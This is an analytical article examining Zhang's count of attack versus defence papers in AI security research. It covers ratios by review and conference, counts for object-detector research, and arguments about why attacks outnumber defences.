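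The review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while the review of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Dropping one of these reviews changes the ratio from 1.24 to 1.10 or 1.92, so the ratio is not a precise measure of the field.

The direction of the imbalance is more stable than its size. Attacks outnumber defences in every row and in 12 of the 16 individual reviews (Zhang's text gives 11, but the appendix lists 12). The median review cites 1.8 attack papers for each defence paper. However, a review's ratio depends largely on its topic. Zhang points out that the five most attack-heavy reviews each cover a particular kind of attack. Three of the four defence-heavy reviews cover protective techniques: certified robustness, filters against chatbot jailbreaks, and differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about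 any one person's data. A set of 16 reviews on other topics could easily give a different ratio.

The last row covers tools that stop face-recognition systems from identifying people. Zhang counts them as attacks because they make a model fail, but someone trying to avoid surveillance would call them protection.

Zhang examined a second group of papers, ordinary surveys, and could calculate a ratio of attacks to defences for 15 of them. The mean was 2.15, but averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance, making it look much larger than in the first group. Suppose one survey cites four attacks for every defence and another cites four defences for every attack. Their ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.13 even though the surveys lean equally far in opposite directions. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1.

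That set also leaves out a survey of machine unlearning, the study of how to make a trained model forget some of its data. The appendix lists 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers for this survey but gives no ratio. Including the survey lowers the mean to 2.03 and the combined ratio to 1.45.

### Ten to one at a vision conference

The imbalance varies widely between conferences. Of the papers in the 16 reviews, security venues published 189 on attacks and 90 on defences, a ratio of 2.10. AI venues published 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12. Four large machine-learning and AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) each had slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

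The three main computer-vision conferences, where many of the papers on object detectors appear, were far more one-sided, with 4.64 attack papers for each defence paper at CVPR, 10 at ICCV and 17 at ECCV. Zhang suggests that attacks became the usual way to expose weak vision models, while it was hard for defences to stay credible.

Ratios this high can occur when there are only a few defence papers. Seventeen attack papers and one defence paper give a ratio of 17, and a second defence paper would halve it. The review of black-box attacks may also account for many of the vision papers, since it supplies more than a fifth of all the attack citations.

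A more direct count gives a much smaller imbalance. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, searched leading vision and machine-learning venues for papers with "adversarial", "attack" or "defense" in the title, then kept only those about adversarial attacks or defences. Defence papers made up about 40% at vision venues and about 74% at machine-learning venues. If all the rest were attack papers, vision venues had about 1.5 attack papers for every defence paper. This is consistent with Zhang's view that vision researchers lean more towards attacks than machine-learning researchers do, but it suggests that ratios of 10 or 17 result from which papers the reviews cited. The count stops in 2021, and Akhtar and colleagues note that most attacks at the time targeted image classifiers.

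### Counts for object detectors

Nobody appears to have made a similar count of all the research on object detectors, but two reviews describe enough methods to give a rough idea. Winter and colleagues describe 40 attacks and 16 defences, not counting JPEG compression, which they don't consider a complete defence. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how detectors cope with changing conditions, lists 50 attack papers and 18 defence papers.

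| List | Attacks | Defences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and colleagues | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus six patch defences it leaves out | 40 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | 50 | 18 | 2.8 |
| The same, without backdoor attacks | 44 | 18 | 2.4 |

Winter and colleagues describe 16 attacks designed mainly to make objects vanish, the same as the total number of defences they describe. Another eight attacks make a detector mislabel objects, three make it report objects that aren't there, eight cause errors of any kind, and five have several modes or an unusual goal.

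Winter and colleagues omit six of the eleven patch defences in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, including NutNet and NAPGuard, two of the best performers. They also omit some attacks, such as the vehicle camouflage ACTIVE, so adding only the six defences would bias the ratio towards defences. The second row of the table therefore shows how sensitive the ratio is to missing papers, not a better estimate of it.

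Liang and colleagues' list includes about six backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector fails when a chosen trigger appears. The listed defences address a separate problem, attacks on finished detectors. One paper appears under both attacks and defences because it presents an attack on YOLO and a way to train against it.

All four ratios are higher than Zhang's 1.24, but that figure combines 16 reviews, some of them devoted to defences. The individual reviews are a fairer comparison. Their median ratio was 1.8, and six had a ratio above 2.5. Research on detectors therefore looks more attack-heavy than research on most AI security topics, though not exceptionally so.

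An earlier study matched attacks with defences instead of counting each separately. *A Survey on Attacks and Defenses Targeting Region Proposals in Object Detectors*, Larsen's master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reviewed 16 attacks on the part of a detector that proposes and adjusts boxes. Published defences had mitigated only three.

This is a more useful measure than a ratio of papers, since one good defence might stop all 16 attacks. But an attack can lack a defence either because defenders tried to stop it and failed, or because they never tested a defence against it. For example, adversarial training might reduce the effect of several attacks that nobody has run against an adversarially trained detector.

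### Why attacks are easier to publish

Zhang attributes the imbalance to incentives. An attack paper can be new because it uses a new method, applies a known method to a new target (such as a newly released model), or shows that a system fails under conditions nobody had tested. Zhang cites a review of attacks that try to work out whether a given text was in a language model's training data. The review describes a surge of papers on these attacks after the release of the GPT models, many of them with weak evaluations. Researchers can similarly try an old patch method on each new version of the YOLO object detector.

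A defence's heavier burden of proof also grows over time, as researchers try new attacks on it. Suppose each new adaptive attack has a 10% chance of breaking a certain defence, and that the attacks are independent. The chance that the defence survives ten of them is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The attackers therefore have a 65% chance of breaking it, even though each would probably fail alone. Many real attacks use the same techniques, so they are not independent, and the defence's chances are somewhat better than this. But the example shows why a defence that looks strong in its own paper often looks weaker a few years later.

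Zhang adds that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions. For example, gradient inversion attacks, which reconstruct private training data from the model updates shared during training, tend to work best when each update comes from a single example. Defenders also have to cover more realistic settings and check that their method causes no other problems. Zhang cites a review that found that a defence against one threat can make a model more vulnerable to another, such as a loss of privacy.

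Defences also usually take more resources to build than attacks. Zhang gives the example of stealing a neural network by measuring physical signals from the chip that runs it. Researchers can do this in a laboratory with ordinary equipment, but stopping it may require a new chip design. An attacker can target an object detector with only a printer and one surrogate detector, but Liang and colleagues say that a defence has to balance robustness against accuracy on clean images and computing requirements, and that training a robust model takes large and varied datasets.

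These are plausible reasons why researchers would write more attack papers, but Zhang has little direct evidence that they cause the imbalance. The counts cover papers cited in literature reviews, not those that conferences rejected. If a conference received 100 attack papers and 50 defence papers and accepted 20% of each, it would publish 20 and 10, a ratio of 2 to 1 without any preference among its reviewers. Submission and acceptance figures would help to separate reviewer bias from researchers' choice of topic. Either result could be consistent with Zhang's argument, since researchers may choose attacks because they expect them to be easier to publish. The remedies would differ, however, and Zhang leaves the choice of remedy to future work.

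Zhang also argues that attacks keep their prestige after they go out of date because readers treat them as discoveries about how a system works, and defences as temporary repairs. The record for detectors is more mixed, since attack papers can also fail a retest, as TOG and AFOG did when Winter and colleagues considered them for their benchmark. However, fewer people have a reason to retest attacks than defences.

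### The case for mapping threats first

Zhang sets out, in order to answer it, the objection that the imbalance might be what the field needs. On this view, nobody can build a reliable defence before understanding how a system fails, so more defence papers at an early stage would produce weak or misleading protection. Attack research can also reduce alarm. One review in Zhang's sample found that some gradient inversion threats were weaker than earlier papers had claimed.

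Zhang accepts this for new areas but not for adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for more than a decade. If attack papers outnumbered defence papers only because researchers were still exploring the field, the gap should shrink as the field matures, but it widened from 2017 to 2022.

That argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because both counts were growing, and the gap between them can widen even if the ratio of attack to defence papers stays the same. For example, if a field goes from 12 attack papers and 10 defence papers a year to 120 and 100, the gap grows from 2 papers to 20 while the ratio stays at 1.2. To show that the field became more one-sided, Zhang would need the ratio for each year, adjusted for reviews citing older papers more fully.

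Research on object detectors supports both positions. Researchers thoroughly studied attacks on YOLO and Faster R-CNN long ago, so another patch that fools YOLOv3 is unlikely to teach defenders much. But they have developed few attacks against newer transformer detectors, and without such attacks nobody can tell whether a defence for those detectors works.

The steady supply of new models therefore fits either explanation. Zhang treats it as a source of easy novelty, while a supporter of more attack research could answer that each new design needs testing. It is useful to ask whether a particular attack paper changes what a defender should do, for example by breaking a defence that had survived every earlier test, but counting papers can't answer that.

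### Defences that nobody uses or describes

Another objection is that the field lacks usable defences rather than published ones. Companies may ignore a defence because it slows the system down, reduces accuracy or requires new hardware, and more papers on such defences would not help. The detector defences PAD and ObjectSeeker, for example, run too slowly for a moving car.

Companies may also use defences they don't disclose. Zhang cites a review of attacks that copy models from phones and other devices, which reports being "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several of the threats it covers. This shows how little firms publish, but it doesn't show that they lack protection. Companies gain little by publishing their fixes, whereas an attack on a commercial product makes a good paper.

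If this happens often, paper counts exaggerate the shortage of real protection, but it is hard to tell how often it does. For example, most of Wang, Xie and colleagues' attacks on commercial cars failed, partly because the attacks transferred poorly and the cars remember signs, but outsiders can't determine whether deliberate defences also contributed.

Zhang concedes much of this objection and broadens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance, benchmarks and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But a secret defence does not help other developers, and independent researchers cannot run an adaptive attack on it with full knowledge of its design. Zhang therefore sees the lack of public knowledge as another reason to reward published defence work. This is a fair reply, but it changes the original complaint from too few defence papers to too little defensive work of any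 kind being open to inspection.

### A claim of balance

Liang and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe attack and defence research on detectors as in a "dynamic balance", in which defences improve as attacks do, and say that researchers have responded quickly to new attacks. Winter and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that attacks have progressed a lot in recent years and defences have not.

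Liang and colleagues list almost three attack papers for every defence paper, but this doesn't refute their claim about how defenders respond, because a few general defences could keep up with many similar attacks. The better evidence for the claim is a table of results that they collected from published papers. When SSD was tested on the VOC photographs under an attack on the classification loss, its mAP was 1.8% without a defence, 29.1% with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training (2019), 45.9% with RobustDet (2022) and 51.1% with AIAD (2022). On the more varied COCO photographs, neither RobustDet nor AIAD did better than about 20%, and Liang and colleagues say that such defences need further work.

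The apparent steady progress in the VOC figures depends on attacks that the defences' own developers ran. RobustDet's score had already collapsed in Li, Chen and Hu's retest, because its discriminator could miss attacks made in small steps. AIAD also relies on a discriminator, which estimates an attack's strength. Its developers designed it to handle attacks with different numbers of steps, so it may do better, but its score of 51.1% needs the same independent test before it counts as evidence that defences are keeping up.
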